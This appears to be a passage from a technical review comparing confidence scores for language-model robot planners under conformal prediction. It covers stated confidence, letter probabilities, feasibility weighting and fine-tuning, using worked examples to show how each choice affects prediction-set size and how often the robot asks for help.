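On general questions, CalibSFT alone cut the calibration error almost in half but made the model worse at ranking its answers, so choosing a model by calibration error alone would have favoured the one with the worse ranking. Even after RLCR, the model's accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard maths benchmark than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower. Conformal calibration compares scores between tasks, so a robot whose planner had this problem would treat hard instructions much like easy ones.

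Both kinds of training need access to the model's weights. Without such training, Del and colleagues found that a single stated confidence from three open reasoning models had an average AUROC of .713 in maths, .738 in science and engineering, and .685 in the humanities. In science and engineering, that is about what agreement among five samples achieved, with a fifth of the compute. AUROC ranged from .574 for law to .792 for business. With up to eight samples, averaging the stated confidence of those that gave the majority answer raised the three averages to .814, .783 and .726.

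Confidence scores from stronger models are not reliably better at separating right answers from wrong ones. *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (2026) measured the AUROC of confidence in 33 models on MMLU questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored .765 and GPT-5.4 scored .649, while the much smaller open-weight gpt-oss-20b scored .793. These figures don't show that the smaller model is better at judging its own answers in general, because a stronger model makes fewer errors and those that remain may be harder to detect. GPT-5.4's AUROC also varied by topic, from .818 on applied questions to .539 in its weakest area.

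Replies can also be unusable. The *Atlas* excluded items from 16 models, including 519 of 1,500 from Gemini 2.5 Pro, because the answer or the confidence could not be read. A robot needs a fixed score for unreadable replies, as it does for missing letters.

Results from other tests are less consistent. *Concurrent Criterion Validation of a Validity Screen for LLM Confidence Signals* (2026) classified the confidence of Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 as invalid, although Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest AUROC of the Gemini models in the *Atlas*. In *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026), GPT-5 had an AUROC of .919, the older GPT-4.1 nano .873 and GPT-5 nano .644. The test had only 108 questions, and GPT-5 got about six wrong, so its AUROC depends on very few errors.

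Calibration error seems to be falling in some model families. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), it fell from .198 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to .086 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and from .141 for Claude Opus 4.5 to .069 for Claude Opus 4.6. The benchmark also reports the Brier score, the average squared gap between confidence and outcome, which gives some indication of how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones. A model that always stated its own accuracy p as its confidence would have a Brier score of p(1 − p). Claude Opus 4.6 was right 76% of the time, which gives a baseline of .182. It scored .103, so its confidence helped to separate right answers from wrong ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash was right 61% of the time and scored .227, barely better than its baseline of .239.

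None of these benchmarks tests the ability to notice that an instruction is ambiguous.

### Stated confidence on robot tasks

Yin, Bai and colleagues compared several of these questions on KnowNo's kitchen and tabletop tasks in *Towards Reliable LLM-based Robot Planning via Combined Uncertainty Estimation* (2025). The planner was Llama 3.3 70B in the kitchen and Llama 3.2 8B on the tabletop, both open models from 2024.

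With the simplest prompt, the planner gave an action and a confidence from 0 to 100. A second prompt had it reason step by step first, and a third had it give its k best guesses, each with a probability. With a fourth, it broke the problem into steps, stated its confidence in each, and then gave a final answer with an overall confidence. In self-probing, the planner wrote an action first, and a later query asked how confident it was in that action. A variant used the token probability of "yes" instead of a stated confidence.

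Yin and colleagues used two measures. The first is the rank correlation between a method's scores and the planner's success. The second, SR-HR-AUC, simulates requests for help by handing tasks to a person, least confident first, and tracks how fast the overall success rate rises. The measure is 0 for a random order and 1 for an order that puts every failure first.

| Score | Kitchen, correlation | Kitchen, SR-HR-AUC | Tabletop, correlation | Tabletop, SR-HR-AUC |
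|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | .221 | .236 | .328 | .293 |
| Stated confidence after reasoning | .247 | .273 | .312 | .320 |
| k guesses with probabilities | .254 | .286 | .155 | .146 |
| Stepwise confidence | .247 | .297 | .161 | .192 |
| Self-probing, percentage | .111 | .120 | .282 | .301 |
| Self-probing, probability of "yes" | .181 | .094 | not reported | not reported |
| KnowNo's top letter probability | .336 | .395 | .302 | .351 |
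| Ambiguity question | .433 | .371 | not tested | not tested |
| CURE (described below) | .454 | .534 | .635 | .732 |

Letter probabilities did better than every form of stated confidence in the kitchen, but on the tabletop they did about as well as the simpler prompts. The reported p-values imply about 300 tasks in each setting, so each correlation has a standard error of roughly .06, and most gaps between the forms of stated confidence could be due to chance. Elaborate prompts did not consistently do better than simple ones. Stepwise confidence was among the better prompts in the kitchen and among the worst on the tabletop. Asking for k guesses, the only one of these prompts that scores several actions at once, showed the same pattern.

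The ambiguity question did better than any request for a percentage. The planner picks every object and every destination that fits the instruction, and the instruction counts as ambiguous if more than one of either fits. The main text describes the result as a confidence of 0 or 1, but a formula in the appendix also includes the outputs of trained networks, so it is unclear how well the question works on its own. The kitchen tasks include many ambiguous instructions, which would favour a question about ambiguity over one about correctness.

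CURE, Yin and colleagues' own method, does not ask the planner anything. It feeds the instruction, the scene and the finished plan to Llama 3.2 8B and reads that model's internal values. A small trained network uses them to estimate A, the chance that the instruction is ambiguous, and p, the chance that the plan will succeed. Another part measures F, how unfamiliar the task is, by training one network to imitate a fixed random network on known tasks. The imitation is poor on tasks unlike those. The final uncertainty is

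U = 1 − (1 − 0.6A) · p + 30F.

When p = .80 and F = .002, the uncertainty is .28 for a clear instruction (A = .05) and .69 for an ambiguous one (A = .90).

CURE had the best results on the tabletop by a wide margin. Its kitchen results may overstate its performance, because Yin and colleagues chose the weights 0.6 and 30 in that environment. They acknowledge that the trained networks transfer poorly to other sets of tasks and that the uncertainty still needs calibrating against actual success rates. The comparison gives each plan one score, so it measures how well a method chooses which tasks to hand over, but not how large the prediction sets from each score would be.

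### Scores from a second model

In the kitchen tests, CURE used an 8-billion-parameter model to score plans from a 70-billion-parameter one. Because CURE reads only the text of the plan, it would also work with a planner available only through an API.

In the simplest version of this idea for KnowNo, a closed planner would write the options and an open-weight model would answer the lettered question, which gives a probability for every letter. Alternatively, a judge model could grade each option from 1 to 5. Whole-number grades create many ties, but if the judge has open weights, the engineer can average the grades, weighted by their probabilities. For example, a judge that gives 4 a probability of .6 and 5 a probability of .4 has an average grade of 4.4.

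Coverage still holds if the planner and the second model stay the same between calibration and use, and if the engineer keeps any tasks used to train the scorer, as in CURE, out of the calibration set.

Set size depends on how well the second model ranks the correct action, so a weak scorer can produce large sets even when the planner is good. Suppose the planner's first choice is right in 380 of 400 calibration tasks, so a robot that always followed it would succeed 95% of the time. If the second model scores the correct action below .05 in 50 of those tasks, then at ε = 0.1 the threshold also falls below .05. Most sets would then hold several options, and the robot would keep asking for help to reach a 90% target that the planner already exceeds on its own.

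Mixing the two models' confidences can recover some of the planner's knowledge. *Llamas Know What GPTs Don't Show* (2023) proposes the score (1 − α)C_M + αC_S, where C_M is the main model's stated confidence and C_S is the second model's confidence. In the example, let α = 0.5 and let C_M be 1 for the planner's first choice and 0 for every other option. The correct action then scores at least .50 in the 380 tasks where the planner chose it, so the threshold is at least .50. Options the planner did not choose score at most .50, so the robot would act alone on almost every task and still meet the 90% target. However, it might rarely ask about ambiguous instructions if these are a small share of its tasks. The engineer has to choose α before calibration or on separate tasks.

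The same paper paired GPT-4's answers to questions with the confidence of a second model, Llama 2 70B. This confidence was a better guide to whether the answers were correct than the confidence GPT-4 stated in words. However, Llama 2's confidence referred to its own answer, which could differ from GPT-4's. A robot would need a score for each of the planner's options, so the lettered question suits it better.

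Newer models built to return probabilities could also serve as scorers. *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (2026) tested six "decision models", which attach a probability to the option they choose. AUROC ranged from .784 for Kev 4B to .901 for JEV 1.13, with GPT-6 Luna Decisions at .895. The models differed more in their error rates on answers with a probability of at least .90, which were 1.7% for JEV 1.13 and 10.8% for Solar Decide. To build a prediction set, a robot would also need probabilities for the options the model did not choose.

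None of these three tests used conformal prediction, and only CURE's involved robot tasks. The closest example with a conformal threshold is *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, where a vision-language model checks a robot's proposed behaviour. That supports using a separate judge, but it does not show whether replacing a closed planner's own stated confidence with an open model's scores would reduce how often the planner asks for help. An engineer can test this by scoring one set of labelled tasks both ways and comparing the help rates at the same ε.

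## How the choice of score changes set size and help rate

Apart from ties, any two scores calibrated at the same ε give the same coverage. The choice of score changes how many wrong actions enter the prediction sets alongside the correct one, and therefore how often the robot asks for help.

### A few low scores fix the threshold

In the nine-task example with ε = 0.2, the threshold is .30 because the correct action in task 8 scored .30. If a better scoring method gave that action .45, the threshold would rise to .45. In the two-bowl task, the metal bowl at .35 would then drop out of the prediction set, and the robot would use the plastic bowl without asking.

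Raising any of the seven higher scores, even to 1, would leave the threshold at .30. Average confidence in the correct action therefore poorly predicts the help rate. If the six highest scores each fell by .05 and task 8 rose from .30 to .45, the average would drop from .633 to .617, but the threshold would rise.

A single bad score can also change what the robot does on unrelated tasks. If the correct action in task 5 had scored .05 instead of .70, the threshold would fall from .30 to .10. Suppose someone then asks for a Coke to go in the top drawer, and the options score .80, .12, .05, .02 and .01. At a threshold of .30 only the first option qualifies and the robot acts, but at .10 the second also qualifies, so the robot asks for help.

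When the hard tasks are all of one kind, they can lower the threshold for every other task. Suppose 60 of 400 calibration tasks use vague quantities such as "a few blocks", and the correct action scores below .05 in 45 of them. At ε = 0.1 the threshold is the 40th-lowest score, so it falls below .05, and the robot starts asking for help with other tasks, such as fetching a Coke. An engineer who can recognise vague quantities from the wording can calibrate those 60 tasks separately. The robot would still ask about most vague quantities, but the other 340 tasks would give a higher threshold for everything else. The guarantee then holds for each kind of task, though the threshold for the smaller group is the sixth-lowest of only 60 scores and will vary more by chance.

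For lettered options, the threshold also limits the size of the set. The five scores add up to 1, so at most three options can reach .30 and at most two can reach .45. Above .50, at most one option can enter the set, so the robot asks for help only when the set is empty. Self-evaluation scores have no such limit because the planner judges each option separately.

### Smaller sets do not always mean fewer questions

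The robot asks one question whether the set is empty, has two options or has five, so smaller sets do not always mean fewer questions. In the tabletop simulation by Ren and colleagues, instructions that were vague about number gave slightly smaller sets on average than instructions that were vague about position (2.17 options against 2.23), but the robot asked for help more often (a rate of 0.79 against 0.69).

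If no set is empty, the average number of options the person sees when the robot asks is 1 + (S − 1)/h, where S is the average set size and h is the help rate. This is about 2.5 for vague numbers, where the robot asked more often, and 2.8 for vague positions.

Sadinle, Lei and Wasserman (2019) proved the earlier result that a single threshold gives the smallest average sets when the scores are true probabilities. Each option added to a set increases its size by one and the coverage by the option's probability. Including the most probable options first, across all tasks, therefore reaches a coverage target with the smallest average set size, and a single threshold includes them in that order. When a planner is overconfident on some tasks and underconfident on others, a single threshold includes options in the wrong order and the result no longer applies.

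Even with perfect probabilities, the theorem is about set size, not how often the robot asks for help. Suppose the target coverage is 75%. In 60 of every 100 tasks, the robot has two plausible options, with probabilities .65 and .35. In the other 40, it has five, one at .40 and four at .15 each.

| Rule | Two-option tasks | Five-option tasks | Coverage | Average set size | Questions per 100 tasks |
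|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single threshold at .35 | keep both | keep the top one | 76% | 1.6 | 60 |
| Ask only about five-option tasks | keep the top one | keep all five | 79% | 2.6 | 40 |

The single threshold gives smaller sets, while the other rule asks a third fewer questions. Fewer questions are not necessarily better, though. Under the other rule, the robot asks only about five-option tasks, and it rules out none of the options when it asks. It guesses wrong in 21 of the 60 two-option tasks without giving the person a chance to intervene.

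### Simple Set and running totals

The way a program turns scores into a set also matters. Ren and colleagues tested this with a baseline called Simple Set, which uses the same letter probabilities as KnowNo and adds options from the most probable down until their total probability exceeds 1 − ε.

Under Simple Set, the robot acts alone when the top option's score is high enough, whereas under KnowNo's threshold this usually depends on whether the runner-up's score is low enough. The two tasks below show the difference, with a Simple Set cut-off of .58 and a KnowNo threshold of .30.

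| Option scores | Simple Set | Single threshold |
|---|---|---|
| .50, .13, .13, .12, .12 | keeps 2, asks | keeps 1, acts |
| .60, .38, .01, .01, .00 | keeps 1, acts | keeps 2, asks |

In the first task, Simple Set adds an option with a score of 0.13 only because the total would otherwise fall below the cut-off. In the second, the robot ignores a strong competing option.

Simple Set, like Ensemble Set, has no calibration step. To compare it fairly with KnowNo, Ren and colleagues adjusted its ε until its planning success in simulation matched KnowNo's, then ran both on real robots.

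| Robot trials | Method | ε | Correct plans | Average set size | Help rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting food with an arm | KnowNo | 0.25 | 76% | 1.72 | 58% of steps |
| | Simple Set | 0.42 | 76% | 2.04 | 72% of steps |
| Kitchen tasks | KnowNo | 0.15 | 87% | 2.22 | 67% |
| | Simple Set | 0.24 | 87% | 2.38 | 81% |

KnowNo's help rate was 14 percentage points lower in both settings. In the tabletop simulation, the reduction reached 24% at some success levels and was larger for more ambiguous instructions. Because the success rates matched, the gap comes mostly from the shape of the rule, not the calibration. Without the adjustment, Simple Set at ε = 0.25 needed help at 87% of sorting steps.

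KnowNo sometimes didn't ask for help when the robot probably should have. In one kitchen scene with a Sprite and a Coke on the counter and two drawers, the instruction was to put "the soda" in the drawer. Simple Set kept three options, while KnowNo kept only the Coke in the top drawer, which happened to be what the person wanted. Ren and colleagues attribute KnowNo's single option to the model's bias towards the top drawer.

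Adaptive conformal methods use a running total as the nonconformity score, adding the probability of the correct action to the probabilities of all options ranked above it. In the nine-task example, the correct action ranked first in tasks 1 to 7, so its total is just its own score. Suppose one wrong option outranked the correct action in each of the other two tasks, with a score of .40 in task 8 and .80 in task 9. The totals for those tasks are then .70 and .90. The eighth-smallest of the nine totals is .90, so for a new task the program adds options in rank order until their total reaches .90.

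The two-bowl task again gets both bowls. But the request to put the Coke in the top drawer, whose top two scores are .80 and .12, also gets two options, so the robot asks. This happens because a correct action with a high score also has a high total. A planner that is right and confident therefore raises the cut-off, and clear tasks get unnecessary options. Common variants reduce this effect by counting only a random part of the last option's probability, or by penalising long lists as RAPS does.

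Adaptive rules aim to give larger sets to harder tasks, so that coverage is more even between hard and easy ones. This is appealing for a robot that receives many ambiguous instructions. But if answering a question takes the same effort whether it offers two options or four, adding options to the sets of clear tasks is an inefficient way to even out coverage.

### Asking about the right tasks

A help rate can be too low. Ren and colleagues tested a two-armed robot using only ambiguous instructions, such as a request to pass an object without saying where the person stood. The robot asked for help 92% of the time, which was close to the correct rate.

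*Introspective Planning* (Liang, Zhang and Fisac, 2024) introduced measures of whether the planner asks questions on the right tasks. It defines a task as ambiguous when more than one action fits the instruction.

- The over-asking rate is the share of clear tasks on which the robot asks for help.
- The overstepping rate is the share of mistakes among the tasks on which the robot acts alone.
- The exact set rate is the share of tasks in which the set contains every valid action and nothing else.

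Their help rate counts only sets with more than one option, so it excludes cases where the robot stops because the set is empty.

One method adds solved examples to the prompt before the planner scores the options. A person marks the valid options in 400 example tasks, and the model explains why they are valid. For each new instruction, a program adds the three examples with the most similar wording to the prompt. The planner then writes its own explanation and answers with a letter, whose probability is the confidence score. The examples must stay out of the calibration set, because otherwise the planner would see the answer to the task it was being scored on.

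Liang and colleagues tested the method with GPT-4 Turbo (2023) on 200 kitchen tasks that included hazards such as plastic trays in ovens. They also tested an uncalibrated "direct" version, in which the planner writes an explanation and then lists the valid options. The target for the two conformal methods was 85%.

| Percentages | KnowNo | Introspective, conformal | Prompt Set | Introspective, direct |
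|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set contains what the person wanted | 84.5 | 87.5 | 82.5 | 96.5 |
| Help rate | 77.5 | 63.0 | 63.0 | 67.5 |
| Over-asking | 51.3 | 6.4 | 3.8 | 0.0 |
| Overstepping | 35.3 | 21.6 | 36.2 | 3.8 |
| Exact sets | 37.5 | 58.0 | 73.5 | 93.0 |
| Set contains an unsafe option | 7.0 | 3.0 | 3.5 | 0.5 |
| Robot does something unsafe without asking | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 |

The conformal version of the new method asked for help less often than KnowNo and almost never asked about clear tasks. KnowNo acted unsafely in two of the 200 tasks and the new method in three, too few cases to tell whether the new method is safer.

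On KnowNo's original kitchen tasks, also with GPT-4 Turbo, both conformal methods had a success rate of 83.0%. The introspective planner had a lower help rate than KnowNo, at 60.5% against 72.0%, because it asked for help on fewer clear tasks. The published rates imply that 63 of the 200 tasks were clear and 137 were ambiguous. KnowNo asked for help on 30 clear tasks and 114 ambiguous ones, while the introspective planner asked on 2 clear tasks and 119 ambiguous ones. A planner that asked for help on every ambiguous task and no others would have had a help rate of 68.5%.

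Reasoning before the letter could have made the score unreliable, as it does when the reasoning always settles on one bowl. The examples probably prevent this, because their explanations name every action that fits. After the planner writes that "that drink" could mean the orange soda or the Pepsi, it should be more likely to split the probability between two letters.

The help rate also depends on the language model. On the tasks with hazards, KnowNo had an 84.5% success rate with both GPT-3.5 (text-davinci-003) and GPT-4 Turbo, but it asked for help on 94.0% of tasks with GPT-3.5 and 77.5% with GPT-4 Turbo. As the coverage guarantee would predict, the better model reduced requests for help without changing the success rate.

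The direct version did best on every measure in the table except the help rate, where lower is not necessarily better. One reason is that conformal prediction is designed to meet its target, not exceed it. A planner whose own lists contain the right action 96.5% of the time loses some correct actions when calibration brings it towards 85%. A user could raise the target, but the planner would then ask more questions. The direct version has no such setting, and its success rate fell to 92.0% on 100 tasks with unfamiliar objects and instructions. The method would not warn the robot's owner of a larger drop.

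The conformal sets are also less likely to be exact because KnowNo's calibration uses only the score of one intended action per task. Liang and colleagues tried calibrating on whole sets instead. For each non-empty combination of options (31 when there are five options), they asked the model whether it contained all the valid options and no others, and used the probability of "yes" as the combination's score. The resulting sets were too cautious for this approach to replace the simpler method, though the robot overstepped less than with the two methods they compared it with.

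### Why Prompt Set did better than before

Prompt Set, in which the planner writes down every option that might be right, had the worst trade-off in Ren and colleagues' tabletop tests. But in Liang and colleagues' tests, it produced exact sets almost twice as often as KnowNo and asked fewer questions.

The stronger model explains part of the change. On the same tasks with hazards, Prompt Set's exact set rate was 47.0% with GPT-3.5 and 73.5% with GPT-4 Turbo, and its success rate rose from 69.5% to 82.5%. Ren and colleagues had used PaLM 2-L, which is closer in age to GPT-3.5. Liang and colleagues also report results on clear, ambiguous and unfamiliar kitchen tasks, but their Prompt Set figures are identical for both models. That is probably a copying error, so those results don't show how much the model matters.

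The tasks also differ in how many valid actions an instruction allows. On the tabletop, "next to the green bowl" can mean any of four positions, and the person has only one in mind. A planner that lists a single position will be right about a quarter of the time. Prompt Set succeeded in 35% of these tasks, which suggests that it usually left out most of the positions. Many kitchen instructions have only two or three valid actions, so a short list is more often complete.

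Different measures also favour different methods. The exact set rate rewards a planner for listing all the valid actions. Ren and colleagues compared success with the amount of help, and Prompt Set does worse on that comparison because its user can't adjust the balance between the two. On 200 tasks that all involved a safety hazard, its success rate with GPT-4 Turbo fell to 55.0%, while KnowNo's was 83.0%. KnowNo's higher success came with a help rate of 78.0%, compared with 43.0% for Prompt Set, and 64.0% of KnowNo's sets contained an unsafe option.

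### Combining confidence with feasibility

Some options should never reach the person because they involve missing objects or dangerous actions. Mullen and Manocha (2024), in *LAP, Using Action Feasibility for Improved Uncertainty Alignment*, remove these options by multiplying each option's letter probability by a feasibility score. The method is also called LBAP.

The experiments tested three feasibility scores. The simplest is 1 if every object in the action appears in the robot's description of the scene, and 0 otherwise. Another averages the probabilities that an image-recognition model gives to each object in the camera picture. The third is the probability that a language model gives to "True" when asked whether the action is "possible and safe" in the scene.

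In the two-bowl task, suppose the third score, feasibility, is .95 for the plastic bowl and .05 for the metal one. The plastic bowl's confidence score drops from .55 to about .52, and the metal bowl's from .35 to about .02. If correct actions in the calibration tasks also have feasibility scores of about .95, the threshold drops only from .30 to about .29. Only the plastic bowl is then above the threshold, so the robot puts it in the microwave without asking. Feasibility would not help the robot choose between two plastic bowls.

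Mullen and Manocha ran the comparison with GPT-4 on KnowNo's two sets of tasks. They used the scene-description score for the simulated tabletop, and multiplied that score by the "possible and safe" score for a wheeled robot in a real kitchen. The robot had no arm, so a person picked up the objects.

| Tasks | Success rate | KnowNo's help rate | LAP's help rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated tabletop | 60% | 30.1% | 8.9% |
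| Real kitchen | 70% | 63% | 42% |

These reductions are large, but they may not hold at a target success rate of 85% or 95%. Mullen and Manocha tried thresholds from almost 0 to 0.7 on the test tasks instead of calibrating one, and compared help rates at equal success. They also count a help request only when a set holds more than one option. The help rate therefore leaves out empty sets, which tend to occur at the high thresholds that go with a 60% success rate.

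An engineer can calibrate the product in the usual way, since coverage holds for any score. The risk is that the feasibility check rejects correct actions. If the scene description lists a "mug" and the planner writes "pick up the cup", exact matching gives the right action a score of 0, and enough zeros lower the threshold to 0, as they do with sampling frequencies. A graded feasibility score is safer than one that can only be 0 or 1.

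The "possible and safe" question adds one query per option, but a cheaper model can answer it. When Mullen and Manocha used GPT-3.5 Turbo only for that question, the help rate rose by less than 4% on average. The cheaper model must still return token probabilities.

### Training the planner for smaller sets

CoFineLLM, by Wang and colleagues, goes further and changes the planner itself. Ordinary fine-tuning raises the probability of the correct action. CoFineLLM adds a penalty for wrong actions that would get into the prediction set. For each training example, the penalty is approximately

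λ · max(p_rival − δ, 0) if p_correct ≥ δ, and 0 otherwise,

where δ is the current threshold, p_rival is the probability of the strongest wrong action, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. In the two-bowl task at δ = .30, the metal bowl's .35 would cost .05λ. If the plastic bowl had scored below .30, there would be no penalty, and training would concentrate on getting the answer right. The threshold depends on the model, so the program recomputes it on calibration tasks at regular intervals during training.

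Wang and colleagues trained Gemma 3 1B (2025), a small open model, on 4,000 missions in a simulated grid world. The planner chose among six actions, such as turning left or picking up an object, to follow instructions like "put the yellow ball next to the red key". They then calibrated the trained models at several targets and tested them on 400 new missions.

| Target coverage | Help rate, ordinary fine-tuning | Help rate, CoFineLLM | Missions with no question, ordinary fine-tuning | Missions with no question, CoFineLLM |
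|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 3.7% | 1.0% | 76.3% | 92.2% |
| 90% | 7.2% | 4.4% | 60.0% | 70.3% |
| 95% | 12.7% | 9.7% | 41.2% | 49.8% |
| 96% | 14.4% | 13.3% | 37.8% | 38.3% |

The added penalty improved results at every target, but by less as the target became stricter. Ordinary fine-tuning accounted for most of the overall improvement. Before any training, every set contained all six actions and the robot asked for help at every step. At the 95% target, ordinary fine-tuning cut the help rate from 100% to 12.7%, and the penalty cut it by another three percentage points.

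At the 95% target, average set size fell only 2.5%, from 1.138 to 1.109, while the help rate fell by 24%. When a planner mostly produces one-option sets, its average set size is already close to 1 and can't go much lower, so the help rate is more informative.

At the 85% target, CoFineLLM completed 97% of missions correctly, although calibration without ties should keep coverage close to 85%. The difference may arise because Wang and colleagues measure coverage by whether the finished plan is correct, and a grid world usually offers several routes to the same object. A robot could therefore take a step that differs from the labelled one and still succeed.

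The penalty also lowered the help rate in 80 missions in a smaller grid with cars, traffic cones and fire hydrants, from 11.7% with ordinary fine-tuning to 6.0%. These missions used the threshold from the original grid. Both models stayed above 95% coverage, although the guarantee does not apply to such a change of setting.

An earlier training method for image classifiers, which also penalises large sets, failed on this model and left the help rate at 100%. The untrained planner assigned such high confidence to its wrong answers that small changes to its weights hardly affected the penalty. CoFineLLM avoids this by adding its objective to the ordinary training objective.

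For a planner behind an API, the realistic alternative to such training is to use a stronger model. When Mullen and Manocha fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on parts of their method, it did worse on kinds of ambiguity missing from its training data and did not match, overall, a GPT-4 that had not been fine-tuned.

### Confidence over long tasks

Most of these tests involve one decision or a few. In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) tested four language models as tool-using agents on runs of up to 50 steps. The agents' stated confidence did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the step number.

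Stated confidence did poorly on that test, but it may still work as a conformal score. Lin and colleagues mainly measure calibration error at several points along each run. A baseline that uses only the step number can do well on that measure if success rates change steadily over time. But it gives every task the same score at a given step, so a robot could not use it to choose which task to ask about.

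Two of their other findings affect multi-step robots more directly. Errors within a run were correlated, and good calibration at each step did not ensure good calibration for the whole run. Suppose a planner is right 90% of the time at each of two steps and reports 90% confidence at each. Then 90% of runs succeed if the errors at both steps always occur in the same runs, but only 80% succeed if they never do.

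KnowNo's lowest-score rule avoids this problem because it calibrates on whole tasks, so its coverage holds however the errors are related. When errors are concentrated in a few hard tasks, those tasks use up the allowed error rate. The threshold can then be higher, and the planner can ask fewer questions, than if the same number of errors were spread over many tasks.

Lin and colleagues also found overconfidence late in long runs that was not visible in the average over all steps. A robot planner that is confidently wrong at late steps gives the correct action a low score there. Under the lowest-score rule, those scores lower the threshold for every step, so the robot asks for help even at easy early steps. An engineer could divide each score by the typical score of a correct action at that step, estimated on separate tasks, before taking the lowest. The guarantee would still hold, but whether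 the robot asked fewer questions would depend on the planner.

### Comparing the scores with each other

None of these studies compares lettered-option probabilities, sampling frequency, stated confidence and self-evaluation on the same robot tasks with the same conformal procedure. Under conformal calibration, Ren and colleagues compared lettered-option probabilities only with sentence probabilities. Su and colleagues tested LofreeCP, but not on a robot. Yin and colleagues came closest, but they left out sampling and built no prediction sets.

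An engineer can compare scores on their own tasks. The planner generates the options once, so that every score applies to the same list. The engineer then calibrates a threshold for each score on the same tasks, at the same ε, and measures the help rates on new tasks. Reporting these rates separately for clear and ambiguous instructions is useful, because a score that lowers the help rate on both is not obviously an improvement.

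Most of these papers used too few test tasks to detect small differences in help rate. With two separate groups of 200 tasks and help rates around 65%, the standard error of the difference is almost 5 percentage points. The 14.5-point gap between KnowNo and the introspective planner is about three times that, but a 5-point gap could easily be due to chance. Testing both scores on the same 200 tasks is more precise, because only the tasks where switching scores changes the robot's decision contribute to the error. If the decision changed on 30 tasks, 20 in one direction and 10 in the other, the difference would be 5 points with a standard error of about 2.7.

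## Scoring actions that are not on a list

The comparisons so far assume that the robot has a short list of candidate actions to score. A planner that writes its actions as open text or code has no such list. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰ possible ten-token texts, so no program can score them all and keep those that reach a threshold.

Different texts can also describe the same action. In an example from Ren and colleagues, two sentences describe putting a sponge in a drawer, but one mentions opening the drawer before it mentions the sponge, and the other mentions the sponge first. The planner gives each sentence its own probability, although either would satisfy the person. If the planner never writes the right action, no threshold can include it in the prediction set.

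### "An option not listed here"

KnowNo avoids the first two problems by having the planner list its options first. In the first query the planner writes four actions as free text, and in the second it only chooses a letter. Ren and colleagues treat all possible answers as grouped by meaning. The four options are meant to represent the most likely groups, and "an option not listed here" covers the rest. The worked examples in the prompt encourage this, but nothing checks that the four options come from the most likely groups or that they differ in meaning.

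The fifth option's score is therefore the model's estimate of the probability that its list lacks the right action. That estimate can be poor. In one kitchen scene, someone asked for "something to drink", and the list contained all three drinks on the counter, any of which would have been acceptable. Simple Set, the baseline that adds options from the most probable down, returned the bottled tea and "an option not listed here", so the fifth option had outscored the other two drinks. When someone asked for a fruit, it also outscored the orange. KnowNo's threshold excluded the fifth option both times, and the robot acted without asking for help.

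When the fifth option, "an option not listed here", is correct and in the prediction set, the person tells the robot what to do in their own words. KnowNo's rule has the robot carry out an option that is alone in the set, but the fifth option is not an action, so the robot has to ask even when that option is alone. A help rate that counts only sets with several options would miss these questions.

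If the list lacks the right action on a calibration task, the person labeling the task marks the fifth option, "an option not listed here", as correct, and its score helps to set the threshold. Coverage then holds however bad the four proposals are, so the guarantee limits errors without requiring the planner to propose any useful actions. For example, if a planner always writes four useless actions and gives .90 to the fifth option, every prediction set contains only that option. Coverage is 100%, and the tasks succeed because a person dictates each action.

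A planner causes more trouble when it gives the fifth option a low score even though the right action is missing from its list. Suppose the right action is missing on 80 of 400 calibration tasks, and on 50 of those the model gives the fifth option less than .02. At ε = 0.1 the threshold is the 40th-lowest score, so it is also below .02, and the robot asks long questions even on clear tasks. Scoring the same five options differently might help, but proposing better actions would remove the cause. An engineer can tell which fix is needed by counting how often the fifth option is the correct label.

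### Grouping sentences by meaning

The alternative is to sample many complete actions and then sort them into groups. In *Semantic Uncertainty*, which partly inspired KnowNo's design, Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) sampled many answers to a question, used a classifier to group the answers that meant the same thing, and computed the entropy over the groups.

Suppose a planner writes ten differently worded sentences, six of which use the plastic bowl and four the metal one. The entropy over sentences is ln 10 ≈ 2.30, the highest possible with ten samples, and mostly reflects the variety of the wording. The entropy over meanings reflects the planner's doubt about which bowl to use. It is 0.67, and would be 0 if all ten sentences used the plastic bowl.

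A prediction set needs a score for each action, and the natural choice is each group's share of the samples, .6 and .4 in this example. These shares behave like any other sampling frequency, so they have the same problems with ties and zeros.

The scores also depend on how the samples are grouped. Suppose the threshold is .30 and, of 20 samples, 11 are for the plastic bowl, 7 for the metal bowl and 2 for other actions. Correct grouping gives the bowls scores of .55 and .35, so both pass the threshold and the robot asks. If the classifier merges the two bowls, the merged group scores .90, and a program that keeps the most common wording puts the plastic bowl in the microwave without asking. If the classifier instead splits the plastic bowl into three wordings with 5, 4 and 2 samples, none of them reaches .30, so the robot microwaves the metal bowl, the only action left.

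Using the same faulty classifier in calibration and in use preserves coverage, but what the guarantee covers depends on how the engineer labels the tasks. Suppose that on a calibration task the user wanted the metal bowl and the classifier grouped it with the plastic one. If the classifier also decides which group is correct, the program records a score of .90 for this task, and the 90% guarantee covers only "some bowl". If a human labeler checks the sentence that represents the group, they read "plastic bowl" and mark it wrong, and the task scores 0. The guarantee then covers the action the user wanted, but classifier errors lower the threshold and lead to more questions. Human labeling takes more work, but it helps avoid putting the wrong bowl in the microwave.

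### Comparing what the actions do

Unlike answers to trivia questions, robot actions have effects that a program can sometimes check. Ren and colleagues define a task's goal as a set of acceptable states of the robot's surroundings. An engineer could run each sampled action in a simulator and group those that leave the objects in the same places.

Comparing actions by their simulated results suits code especially well. One program might move three blocks with a loop and another with three separate commands. A text comparison could easily treat these programs as different, while simulating them would give the same result. Simulation also takes account of the scene. "Put three blocks in the green bowl" and "put all blocks in the green bowl" mean different things in general, but they are the same action when there are exactly three blocks, as there always are in KnowNo's simulated tabletop tasks.

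The final state doesn't include the path the robot took, so two programs can have the same final state even though one carries the bowl over an open laptop. The engineer also has to decide how far apart two blocks can be and still count as in the same place. The simulator contains only the objects the robot has detected, so it can't show a collision with a glass the camera missed.

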